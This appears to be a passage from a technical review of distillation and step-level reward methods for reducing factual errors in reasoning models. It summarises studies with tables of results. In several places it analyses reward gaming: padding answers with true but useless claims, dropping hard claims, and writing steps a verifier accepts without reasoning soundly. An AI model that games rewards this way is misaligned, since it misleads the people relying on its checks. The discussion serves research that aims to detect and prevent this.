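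Finally, a model can pass by making vague or trivial claims. "Cri-du-chat syndrome is a genetic disorder with several typical signs" contains no false claim and would score 100%, compared with 75% for the original sentence, but it doesn't help to identify the chromosome. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score can rise when a model writes fewer facts or abstains more. Useless but true additions are also hard to detect. Zheng and colleagues tested nine leading models as judges, and the models' average scores were lowest on traces with a redundant step. Counting the supported claims, as in the baseline measurement, makes this strategy less rewarding, as does requiring the trace to include the fact that decides the question, here the location of the deletion.

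## Generating and filtering the teacher's traces

A developer with a teacher, a set of questions and a verifier can build a training set in four stages:

1. The teacher writes several traces for each question.
2. The verifier judges the final answer, the individual steps, or both.
3. The developer keeps the traces that pass, and discards or repairs the rest.
4. The student trains on the questions and the remaining traces.

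When a program filters the traces, "verified" means only that the program accepted them. A strict rule may reject a correct answer because its format differs from the answer key's. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) therefore recommends that developers report how they extracted the answers, which verifier version and filtering rule they used, and how the verifier is known to fail.

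Filtering removes the most traces from hard questions and leaves some with none. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) lists two ways to replace a failed trace. The developer can give the teacher the right answer and ask for an explanation, or ask it to correct its failed reasoning to fit that answer. Another option is to keep the steps before the first error and let the teacher continue from there. This works only if the verifier locates the error correctly. If the verifier accepts a false step, which Balcan and colleagues call a soundness error, the developer would keep that step. A completeness error, in which the verifier rejects a correct step, would discard sound work.

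### What an imperfect verifier leaves behind

Suppose 20% of a teacher's steps are false, and the verifier rejects 80% of false steps and 10% of true ones. Out of 100 steps, 20 are false and 4 of those pass. Of the 80 true steps, 72 pass. So 4 of the 76 steps that pass, or 5.3%, are false.

A student trains on whole traces, so the share of traces containing a false step also matters. If each trace has eight steps, all eight must pass, and errors are independent, then 0.76⁸, or 11%, of the traces survive. The chance that a surviving trace contains only true steps is (72/76)⁸, or 65%, so about 35% of the survivors still contain a false step, compared with 83% of traces without the filter.

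| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Traces that survive | Survivors with a false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 100% | 83% |
| 80% | 10% | 11% | 35% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% | 34% |
| 95% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| 98% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Lowering the filter's false-alarm rate mainly preserves more traces, while raising its catch rate reduces the share of flawed traces among those it keeps. Sampling nine times as many traces would replace the ones lost to filtering, but 35% of the traces kept would still be flawed.

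Results are much worse for long traces. Only 0.4% of 20-step traces pass the original verifier, and 66% of those that pass contain a false step. A strict filter therefore also shifts the training set towards short traces.

Real errors are seldom independent. One false step often leads to others, so errors may be concentrated in fewer traces, leaving more clean traces than this calculation suggests. But if the verifier always misses the same kind of error, that kind of error will recur in the training set.

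Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured similar rates for ten models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. When the models checked their own first solutions, they caught 61% of the wrong ones and passed 90% of the right ones, but only 52% of the solutions they passed were right. A developer who filtered with such a check would get a training set in which nearly half the solutions were wrong.

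### Showing the teacher the answer

Giving a teacher the answer to a question it failed can help it produce a correct trace, but that trace can teach the student to state an answer before working it out. In the earlier question, a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 20 pencils. A teacher that doesn't know the answer might write "12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 20 = 76." A teacher that has seen the answer might write "The answer is 76. The boxes hold 96 pencils, and selling 20 leaves 76, as expected."

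Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested how showing the teacher the correct answer affects distillation. They used Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, as both teacher and student. It wrote traces for the same mathematics problems under two prompts. One gave only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that reached it. The researchers kept only traces with the right final answer, from the 935 problems that the model had solved under both prompts. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each set of traces and repeated this with three random seeds.

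| Test | Answer hidden | Answer shown | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad level) | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8% | 54.0% | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6% | 40.2% | −2.6 |

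The model scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before training. Training on traces written without the answer left that score unchanged, while training on the other traces clearly lowered it. The differences on the two multiple-choice tests could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that choosing an option requires little derivation.

They measured how early the answer first appeared in each trace. It appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of the traces written with the answer shown, compared with 27% of the others. The student trained on the answer-shown traces learned to state answers early too. On test problems, where it saw no answer, it stated one early in 49% of its traces, compared with 37% for the student trained on the other traces.

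The student trained with the answer shown also wrote longer traces at test time, although its training traces had been shorter. It gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. These figures imply that it also gave wrong answers to about 13% of the problems, roughly three times the other student's rate of about 4%.

The instruction to reason towards the answer caused most of the damage, and showing the teacher the answer did little harm by itself. With that instruction, the MATH-500 score fell by 16.2 points. The drop was only 4.3 points when the prompt showed the answer but told the teacher to derive it first and state it only at the end. With two neutral instructions, it was 1.3 and 0.7 points.

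Filtering the finished traces and editing them each helped in part. A student trained only on the 497 traces that did not state the answer early scored 86.2%, while one trained on the other 438 scored 64.2%. Students trained on hidden-answer traces for the same two groups of problems scored 94.8% and 94.0%, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't explain the gap. Deleting the line that first stated the answer from each of the 438 traces raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%.

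Many developers show the teacher the answer only for questions it has failed, as in STaR, a method for training a model on its own reasoning. In a replica of this approach, 46% of the traces came from prompts that showed the answer. The student scored 91.2% on MATH-500 when trained on all the traces, but 95.2% when trained without the traces from failed questions.

The effect also appeared in programming and with teachers from two other model families. In programming, training on solutions that the teacher wrote while shown the answer lowered scores by 9.5 points, even though every solution had passed its tests. The evidence is weakest for the most common kind of distillation, in which a larger model teaches a smaller one. A student with 1.7 billion weights lost 6.9 points on average, but its three runs gave losses of 16.8 and 4.0 points and a gain of 0.2.

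Lee and colleagues did not test a step checker. A checker that only checked whether each statement is true would pass "The answer is 76", because 76 is the correct answer. It would also have to check whether the statement follows from the lines before it. Hiding the answer from the teacher is simpler, and it adds no work when the teacher can solve the problem.

### Verified searches that a student can't follow

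A program can produce traces with no false steps, but a student model may still not learn the reasoning in them. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) wrote programs to solve nine kinds of puzzle and turned the programs' steps into traces. Patel then used the traces to train a small set of weights added to a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model. On four tasks that needed only lookup or arithmetic, such as writing Roman numerals, the model got at least 99% right.

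The model failed on cryptarithms, puzzles in which symbols stand for unknown digits and operations. Patel's program, which tries a digit for each symbol and goes back when it finds a contradiction, solved about 71% of the puzzles. The model solved between 1% and 7% across the eleven trace designs Patel tried.

The failures consisted largely of false steps. Patel checked 7,566 lines from 100 of the model's traces. In the most common type of line, the model tested some digits and either ruled out a possibility or kept it. The arithmetic was always right, but the conclusion followed from it only 35% of the time. In one line, the model needed a product ending in 4, correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and then concluded that nothing matched.

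Such conclusions were true in the training traces. According to Patel, the model learned their wording but not the test behind them, and then used that wording where it was false. This is a serious counterexample to the hope that training a model on true steps will make it produce true steps in use.

To find the cause, Patel gave the model some or all of the hidden digits for 42 puzzles, which left it less to search for. Accuracy was 3% with no digits, 5% with half of them and 57% with all of them. The model could carry out the working once it no longer had to search.

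For a puzzle about rules that transform eight-bit strings, training on the model's own successful traces worked better than training on traces Patel designed. Patel's traces gave about 5% accuracy because they stated the rule without showing how to find it. Two rounds of training on the model's own successful traces raised accuracy from 53% to 68%. For cryptarithms, the team that won the competition the puzzles came from had its model memorise 4,205 equation patterns with their possible solutions. The model then had to recall the candidates and check them in its trace, which required much less searching.

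The study used one set of puzzles and one training run per setting, so the exact limits may differ elsewhere. Patel suggests checking before training whether a program that never backtracks can solve a reasonable share of the problems. If it can't, a small student is unlikely to learn much from verified traces of the search.

In *Project Aletheia*, Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026) tried to teach backtracking directly. Solving each problem means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of constraints. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote traces that included wrong choices, a conflict marker and a revision. A solver then checked the final values, and 496 of 500 traces passed. The paper calls these "verified reasoning traces", but the solver did not check the steps.

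One copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on the full traces, and another on versions without the mistakes and revisions. On 40 new problems, the first copy twice marked a conflict and revised its choice, and the second never did. If both copies were equally likely to do this, there would be about a one-in-four chance that both cases came from the first. The paper doesn't report accuracy, so it doesn't show that the revisions helped. In its example, the student model sets a variable to false because constraint 1 requires it, finds a conflict with constraint 2, and switches the variable to true, which appears to break constraint 1.

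### When the student leaves the teacher's path

Training on the teacher's finished traces doesn't prepare a student to continue from its own mistakes, a problem that on-policy distillation addresses. If the student gets 5% of its steps wrong, about a third of its eight-step traces will contain an error. Strict filtering makes the problem worse because it also removes traces in which the teacher makes a mistake and recovers.

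One correction keeps the teacher's traces but gives their tokens different weights. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, multiply the training signal for each token by

weight = p_S / (p_S + p_T)

where p_S and p_T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the token. If the student gives it 40% and the teacher 60%, the weight is 0.4. If the student gives it 2% and the teacher 90%, the weight is about 0.02, so the student learns little from a step it would hardly ever have written.

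They tested this with Qwen2.5 models from 2024, a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, using only traces with correct final answers. Ordinary training gave 58.0% on MATH-500, below the 60.2% that the student reached before training with a good prompt. Training with the weights raised the score to 62.6%. A method that trained on the student's own attempts reached 62.8% but took about 16 times as much computation. On school mathematics, where traces are shorter, the weights made almost no difference.

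Among MATH problems that both students answered correctly, GPT-5.4 mini also judged the reasoning flawed in fewer of the weighted student's traces (7%) than the ordinary student's (20%). Some of that difference may arise because the ordinary student usually kept writing after its final answer. Still, it suggests that a change in training can reduce flawed reasoning without a step checker. The weights would also reduce training on facts to which the student assigns low probability, which might limit the harm from unfamiliar facts, but the researchers tested only mathematics.

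Luo and colleagues instead have the teacher take over once the student has a complete solution to a task. The teacher checks the solution and repairs it if necessary, and the developer keeps the record if the final result passes the task's official tests. The student's part stays in the record as context, but the student trains only on the teacher's part, so it can learn to correct a mistake without training on the mistake.

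The researchers compared this with training on complete teacher records, using the same tasks and number of examples. The table shows the share of command-line tasks that Qwen3.5 students completed.

| Student's size | Before training | Complete teacher records | Teacher continues from student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion weights | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| 27 billion | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
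| 35 billion | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

On a different test, which involves fixing bugs in existing software, training on complete teacher traces lowered the smallest student's score from 62.0% to 36.1%. With the other method, the student scored 59.8%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers varied which model wrote the first solution but always trained the student only on the teacher's part. The 9-billion-weight student completed 33.3% of the tasks when it had written the first solutions itself and 29.2% when the teacher had. The source of the mistakes therefore seems to matter, but it probably explains only part of the 8.6-point gap in the table.

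A developer could treat false reasoning steps the same way, by leaving a flagged step in the trace as context and training only on its correction. Luo and colleagues measured task completion, so the effect on false statements remains untested.

### Comparing checked and unchecked training sets

The most direct way to test filtering would be to train copies of one student on equal numbers of step-checked and unchecked traces, then count their factual errors. No such experiment appears to have been published. The closest ones check something other than the reasoning steps or measure something other than factual errors.

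Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, trained students separately on traces with right and wrong final answers. A 4-billion-weight model made 16 attempts at each of 3,000 mathematics problems, giving 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Students trained only on the wrong-answer traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right-answer traces. The students trained on wrong answers also improved on the training problems themselves. One student's accuracy on those problems rose by 21.5 points, compared with 23.3 after training on right answers.

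Yu, Liang and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn how to organise their reasoning, for example by breaking a problem into parts. The results fit that conclusion, but they don't show that false steps are harmless. A trace with a wrong answer may have only one false step, and a trace with a right answer may have one too. The wrong-answer set was also 16% larger and probably contained more traces on hard problems. The experiment shows that accuracy can stay almost the same when the training data gets much worse, so accuracy is a poor measure of what filtering achieves.

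In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained two small models, with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, to answer questions about a given text. A program wrote each trace in two steps, first naming the type of question and then quoting the relevant fact. Both steps were right in one training set and wrong in the other, but the two sets had the same questions and correct final answers.

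Training on wrong steps did not consistently lower answer accuracy. For example, one question was where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was also at Haigazian University. A student trained on wrong steps gave an irrelevant reason, that he had worked at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, and then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

This is the closest existing comparison, because the experiment used a rule to score the student's steps as well as its answers. But the wrong steps quoted irrelevant facts from the text, not false ones, so the score doesn't measure hallucination. The experiment also compares a set of entirely right steps with a set of entirely wrong ones, whereas an ordinary unfiltered set is mostly right.

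Even training on valid traces may not ensure that a student model's own traces are valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes small models trained on valid solutions to artificial school mathematics problems. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of their correct answers came with an invalid trace, but on problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did. Checking only answers is no substitute for checking the steps, since *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* found many false steps behind a distilled medical model's correct answers.

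A fair test of step checking would need an unchecked set with the same questions, the same number of traces and similar trace lengths. Otherwise, with the verifier in the example above, researchers would be comparing a full set with the 11% of traces that passed, and any difference could come from the amount of data or the shorter traces. A third set, checked only by final answer, would show what the step checks add. Researchers would then need to count false claims and abstentions in the students' replies, including replies to questions that depend on factual recall.

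## Training the student with rewards for correct steps

Fine-tuning on filtered traces gives a student examples of correct steps, but no feedback on which of its own steps are false. Reinforcement learning can provide this feedback if a verifier scores the steps in the student's own attempts. It usually comes after fine-tuning, because the student must already be good enough for some of its attempts to earn a reward.

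Most studies of step rewards use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The student makes several attempts at each question, and a program turns each reward into an advantage, which compares the attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

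Suppose four attempts at reducing 16/64 all end in 1/4, two by dividing the numerator and denominator by 16 and two by cancelling the sixes. If only the answer counts, all four get 1 point, every advantage is zero, and the student learns nothing from them. If the verifier adds a point for sound working, the rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1. Their average is 1.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the sound attempts get an advantage of +1 and the flawed ones −1. Step scores can also distinguish between attempts that all end in a wrong answer.

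### Chess claims that a program can check

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues trained models to find the best move in a chess position and rewarded them for correct claims along the way. Chess suits this method because Stockfish, a strong chess program, can supply a reference value for almost every claim.

The researchers turned Stockfish's analysis of 10,000 positions into traces with a fixed layout. For each of the three best moves, a trace gives any capture, check or forced mate, the likely continuation, the lead in pawns and the chance of winning. The researchers trained the models on these traces and then used rewards to train them on 50,000 puzzles.

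Because every claim has a predictable place in the trace, a program can extract it with simple text patterns and compare it with Stockfish's stored result. This needs no language model as judge. It lengthened each training step for an 8-billion-weight model from about 610 to 630 seconds. The reward is

reward = format + move quality + λ × Σ (weight × claim score)

Here λ sets how much the reasoning counts, and the researchers used λ = 1. A separate small network scores the quality of the chosen move from 0 to 1.

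Claims about captures and checks are scored as right or wrong. For a win rate, the model gets full credit within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure, and the credit falls linearly to zero at 10 points. If Stockfish gives 87% and the model writes 82%, the claim scores 1 − (5 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1), or about 0.51. A missing claim scores zero, so the model can't gain by leaving out hard ones. The model is also scored on whether its final move is the one it gave the highest win rate, regardless of Stockfish's figures.

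### Weights that favour the weakest subtask

There are seven kinds of claim score, and some are much easier to earn than others. With equal weights, a model soon earns full marks for recognising checks, and those marks no longer teach it anything. Kim and colleagues therefore keep a running average of each score and give more weight to the subtasks with the most room for improvement:

weight of a subtask = exp[(1 − its average score)/T] ÷ sum of the same term over all subtasks

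The temperature, T, controls how strongly the weights favour weak subtasks. For example, if two subtasks have average scores of 0.9 and 0.3, their room for improvement is 0.1 and 0.7. With T at 0.5, the two terms are exp(0.2) = 1.22 and exp(1.4) = 4.06. Dividing each by their sum, 5.28, gives weights of about 0.23 and 0.77. At T = 1.0, the value the paper lists, the weights would be 0.35 and 0.65. A minimum weight of 0.05 ensures that training still covers what the model has already learned.

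In the run that the paper describes in detail, the weight for recognising checks fell from 0.14 to the minimum within 20 training steps, while the weight for predicting the continuation rose to 0.24. The formula can't produce that fall at T = 1.0, where the smallest possible weight with seven subtasks is 0.058, so the run probably used a lower temperature. This matters to anyone trying to reproduce it.

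The adaptive weights helped only modestly after fine-tuning on 10,000 positions. When the researchers fine-tuned on 1 million positions first, the adaptive weights cut the average win-rate error from 22.0 points with fixed weights to 18.7. A model apparently needs some competence at a hard subtask before extra weight on it helps much.

### Results in chess and arithmetic

All the scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better for all except the win-rate error. "Consistency" is the share of positions in which the model's final move had the highest win rate in its own analysis.

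| Model and training | Best move | Win-rate error | Captures | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, traces only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.399 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-8B, then outcome rewards | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.215 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-8B, then step rewards too | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.615 | 0.978 |
| Distilled Llama 8B, traces only | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.463 | 0.978 |
| Distilled Llama 8B, then outcome rewards | 0.541 | 0.732 | 0.120 | 0.312 |
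| Distilled Llama 8B, then step rewards too | 0.545 | 0.286 | 0.523 | 0.985 |

Outcome rewards more than doubled the share of best moves but made the written analysis worse. Adding step rewards kept the share of best moves nearly the same and made the analysis better than it had been at the start, an improvement that scoring only the moves would have missed.

However, the win-rate error counts each missing claim as an error of 100 points. In a 4-billion-weight model, outcome rewards pushed the error to 1.0, which almost certainly means the model had stopped giving win rates. The rise from 0.310 to 0.452 in Qwen3-8B may therefore also include omissions, which are not hallucinations. Even with step rewards, Qwen3-8B failed to correctly describe nearly four in ten captures.

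Small models depended most on the initial fine-tuning. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with outcome rewards alone never produced a usable answer. After fine-tuning on the traces, it scored 0.514 with outcome rewards and 0.522 when step rewards were added.

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on GSM8K's school math problems, using a model with 0.6 billion weights. The verifier checked each equation and tested whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the trace.

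| Qwen3-0.6B | Right answers | Correct equations | Answer matches trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
| Then outcome rewards | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Then step rewards too | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

Step rewards cut the share of false equations from 34% to under 10%, while the share of right answers barely changed. Outcome rewards slightly improved the arithmetic here, although the paper's abstract describes them as degrading it. They did degrade it, from 0.669 to 0.618, in a version of the model that had only been pretrained.

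The chess and arithmetic results are good evidence that step rewards reduce false steps in derivations. Neither task tests factual recall, because the prompt contains the whole chess position and arithmetic follows rules. The verifier also had a reliable reference for every claim, which is seldom available for factual questions.

### Rewarding sentences that the evidence supports

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, applied step rewards to factual questions. They first compared six ordinary models with six reasoning models on three hallucination tests, and the reasoning models did worse on all three. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 gave truthful answers 53.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 45.2%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.7% on the same test, and a model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 6.9%.

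Li and Ng attribute this mainly to outcome rewards in reinforcement learning, but four of their six reasoning models had learned only by fine-tuning on R1's traces. The scores are also suspiciously low. In HaluEval, one of the tests, the model chooses between two answers, so guessing would give 50%, but the distilled 7-billion-weight model scored 11.6%. Unusable replies or a systematic preference for the wrong option could explain this. The comparison suggests a problem in these models but doesn't measure its size well.

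Their remedy, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), works as follows:

1. The model answers questions that come with matching Wikipedia passages.
2. A program splits the trace into sentences.
3. HHEM-2.1, a small model built to detect unsupported text, compares each sentence with the passages. A supported sentence scores +1, a contradicted one −1 and a neutral one, such as "Wait", 0.
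4. The reward is 1 for a right answer, or 0 for a wrong one, plus the average sentence score.
5. The training program then adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence. In a better-than-average attempt with an advantage of +0.8, the tokens of a contradicted sentence get −0.8 instead. In a worse-than-average attempt, a supported sentence gets a positive value.

The last stage trains the student to produce more true sentences, including those found in failed attempts, and fewer false ones, including those found in successful attempts. Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 such questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the models' scores before and after training, where higher is better.

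| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA (Chinese) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% | 65.2% → 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% | 73.2% → 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% | 77.5% → 86.2% |

These gains come from the whole training programme, including the mathematics, so they overstate what the sentence scores contributed. A better comparison is with a copy of the model that was trained the same way but rewarded only for its answer. FSPO did better than this copy on HaluEval and on competition mathematics throughout training, with replies of similar length. But on HaluEval the models chose between two given answers, which is different from writing one, and the scores don't show whether the models abstained more often.

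An outside test was less favourable. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student, distilled from R1, to answer questions about a given text. A language model judged whether the text supported each answer. The table gives averages over five question sets, with accuracy measured as an F1 score against the known answer.

| Training | Supported answers | Accuracy |
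|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original distillation | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.7% | 47.3 |
| Further distillation from a teacher | 73.1% | 51.9 |
| Outcome rewards | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2 |
| Nie and colleagues' method | 79.8% | 62.3 |

FSPO made the student more accurate but raised the share of supported answers by only 3 points, less than further distillation did. Outcome rewards raised that share much more, but accuracy fell. The drop is odd because the method rewards right answers, and it makes the result hard to interpret.

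Nie and colleagues' own method also uses HHEM-2.1 to find the first unsupported sentence in a trace. The program cuts the trace there, keeps the earlier sentences and has the student write a new continuation. If the original attempt earns 0.2 and the new one 1.0, the shared beginning gets their average, 0.6. Relative to that average, the old continuation gets −0.4 and the new one +0.4, so training mainly corrects the text after the split. The method also rewards or penalises individual sentences, but only when the final answer is right.

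### True sentences that lead nowhere

A student can still earn these rewards with true but useless sentences. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to earlier factual rewards, including FSPO, in *FaithRL*. Their verifier therefore checks whether a step uses the evidence the question requires. In a trace about a film director's birthplace, for example, a true sentence about the film's budget would not count as a faithful step.

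In a successful attempt, steps that use the required evidence get full credit and other steps get less. In a failed attempt, steps that use the required evidence are penalized less than other steps. The reward for the answer also depends on how often the original model was right or wrong, and abstaining needlessly earns a reward of zero.

Gui and colleagues report that their method produced 4.7 points less hallucination and 1.6 points more correct answers than earlier reinforcement-learning methods on three sets of questions that require several facts. The method changes both the answer reward and the step credit, so this comparison can't show how much the step checks contributed. The method also needs questions for which someone has marked the necessary evidence, and developers rarely have that for ordinary requests.

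### KnowRL and the part that abstention plays

All these methods give the student a text to read during training, and two of them also test it with a text. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, instead tested factual recall on SimpleQA. During training, GPT-4o-mini split each trace into separate facts and checked them against retrieved reference passages. The reward adds three parts:

reward = format (±1) + answer (+2 right, +1 abstention, −1 wrong) + share of facts supported

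Ren and colleagues trained two reasoning models with 7 billion weights, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one trained with reinforcement learning. On 300 SimpleQA questions, the distilled model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while abstentions rose from 20.3% to 40.7% and correct answers stayed at 1.7%, or five questions. The other model showed the same pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning of the distilled model reduced abstentions, raising correct answers to 7.7% and wrong answers to 83.3%.

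The researchers also trained copies of the distilled model with parts of the reward removed, which shows where the improvement came from. The correct-answer column below is the total minus the other two columns.

| Reward | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Format and facts | 80.7% | 17.3% | 2.0% |
| Format and answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
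| All three | 57.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| All three, with −1 for abstaining | 78.7% | 20.3% | 1.0% |

Rewarding true facts in the reasoning trace didn't reduce wrong answers by itself. Nearly all of the reduction appeared when the answer reward gave credit for abstaining, and it disappeared when abstaining lost a point. Adding the fact checks to the answer reward lowered the share of wrong answers by another 3 percentage points, or nine questions, which could easily be due to chance. On a Chinese version of the test, adding them raised the share from 41.0% to 58.3%.

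In Ren and colleagues' results, the reward for abstaining seems to be what teaches a model the limits of its knowledge, although they conclude that supervising the steps does this. The share of supported facts in the traces rose during training, and the replies became much shorter. So the step reward may well have made the traces more truthful, but there is little sign that it made the answers more truthful.

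### Factual rewards for long answers

A long answer gives the verifier many claims to check, so the reward can distinguish a mostly true reply from a mostly false one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with this kind of reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The model reasons before it answers, but the verifier checks only the answer, so the training rewards true claims without supervising the reasoning trace.

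The verifier, a faster version of a program called VeriScore, extracts the claims, searches Google for evidence and asks a 70-billion-weight Llama model whether the evidence supports each one. Running these stages in parallel cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. The reward is

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's)

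where T is the number of claims and F the number with support. The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance.

The third term discourages padding. In an early experiment, a model that knew little about the lawyer Leon Wildes gave his profession and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, 15 of them supported, so the first term is 15/21 = 0.71. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims would raise it to 25/31 = 0.81 without removing any false ones. With μ = 0.1, losing the judge's preference would slightly more than cancel that gain.

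The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported per answer | Unsupported per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Accuracy reward | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
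| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The version with the highest share of supported claims gave the least useful answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded relevance halved the number of unsupported claims and increased the number of supported ones, so the improvement did not come simply from writing less. By contrast, fine-tuning alone, on the most accurate of ten sampled answers to each question, raised the share of supported claims to 55.9% but reduced their number per answer from 23.5 to 17.5.

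This result looks the most useful in practice of the factual results. The reward doesn't supply missing facts, so the model has probably learned to prefer claims it can recall reliably. The main doubt is about the measurement, because nobody checked the results by hand. Chen and colleagues used different language models for training and testing, but both versions of the verifier extract claims and search for evidence in much the same way.

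Searching the web for every attempt uses a lot of resources. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that instead prepares a checklist of verified facts in advance and trains a separate model to score truthfulness. The original model could already express the facts on the checklist, so the reward doesn't push the student to state facts it never learned.

### Does the student learn to reason or to pass the check?

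A student that earns step rewards may have learned to write steps that the verifier accepts while choosing its answer in some other way. The risk is greatest with learned scorers, which training can exploit, but it also exists with fixed rules.

Kim and colleagues tested this in chess by altering the finished reasoning and letting the model choose its move again. Changing the order of the win rates changed the final move in 93.6% of positions after training with step rewards, compared with 41.5% after outcome rewards alone. Replacing the move in the conclusion changed the final move in 83.6% of positions after step rewards and 57.8% after outcome rewards alone. The step-rewarded model clearly uses the numbers it writes, but one of its rewards was for choosing the move with the highest stated win rate, so the test partly confirms that this reward worked. The test can't show how the model arrived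 at the win rates, since a model could choose a move first and then give it the highest number.

They also changed the prompt to test whether the training depended on its wording. When the instructions allowed free-form reasoning, the share of best moves fell from 0.542 to 0.494 with step rewards and from 0.518 to 0.477 with outcome rewards. By these figures, the drop was slightly larger with step rewards, at 4.8 points compared with 4.1, although the paper describes it as smaller.

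Three language models then judged the reasoning on a scale from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-8B, the version trained with step rewards averaged 3.42, while an equally accurate version trained with outcome rewards and without the prepared traces averaged 2.58. One person's ratings of 50 traces agreed well with one judge's ratings. But the judges rated relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, and were instructed to ignore whether the numbers were right when rating relevance. Orderly traces would score well on these criteria even if many of their claims were false.

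Step rewards from a model judge worked poorly compared with rewards from fixed rules. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, the student learned to write as if thinking aloud, and GPT-4o rated its reasoning 2.25, compared with 3.42 for the student trained with fixed rules. This supports the objection as it applies to judges of style.

The arithmetic results are better evidence that the student learned more than how to satisfy the check. Kim and colleagues trained one copy of the small model with a reward that checked whether its answers matched the trace but did not check its equations. Its share of correct equations still rose from 0.638 to 0.863. Learning only to satisfy the check would not be expected to improve the student's arithmetic, although it could also have raised this share by writing easier equations.

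The objection is harder to dismiss for factual steps. In KnowRL, a student rewarded only for true facts gave at least as many false answers as before. Gui and colleagues report that the proportion of steps using the right evidence rose by 31.1% on the kinds of questions used in training and by 6.5% on other kinds, so the improvement carried over only weakly.

False steps can still be worth removing when the final answer is right. Nie and colleagues found that the text supported 67.4% of their small student's answers to questions about news articles, but supported every sentence in only 6.0% of its traces. They took traces with a false sentence and a right answer, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the false sentence. The student answered 59.5% of these wrongly. That figure is inflated, because they generated five questions for each trace and kept the one that caused the most errors.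 The result does suggest that a false step beside a right answer can reveal a misreading that will cause a wrong answer to a slightly different question.

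## Teaching the student when not to answer

Rewarding correct reasoning steps can't give a student model a fact it never stored. If the student has no search tool, it must either guess or abstain when a question depends on that fact.

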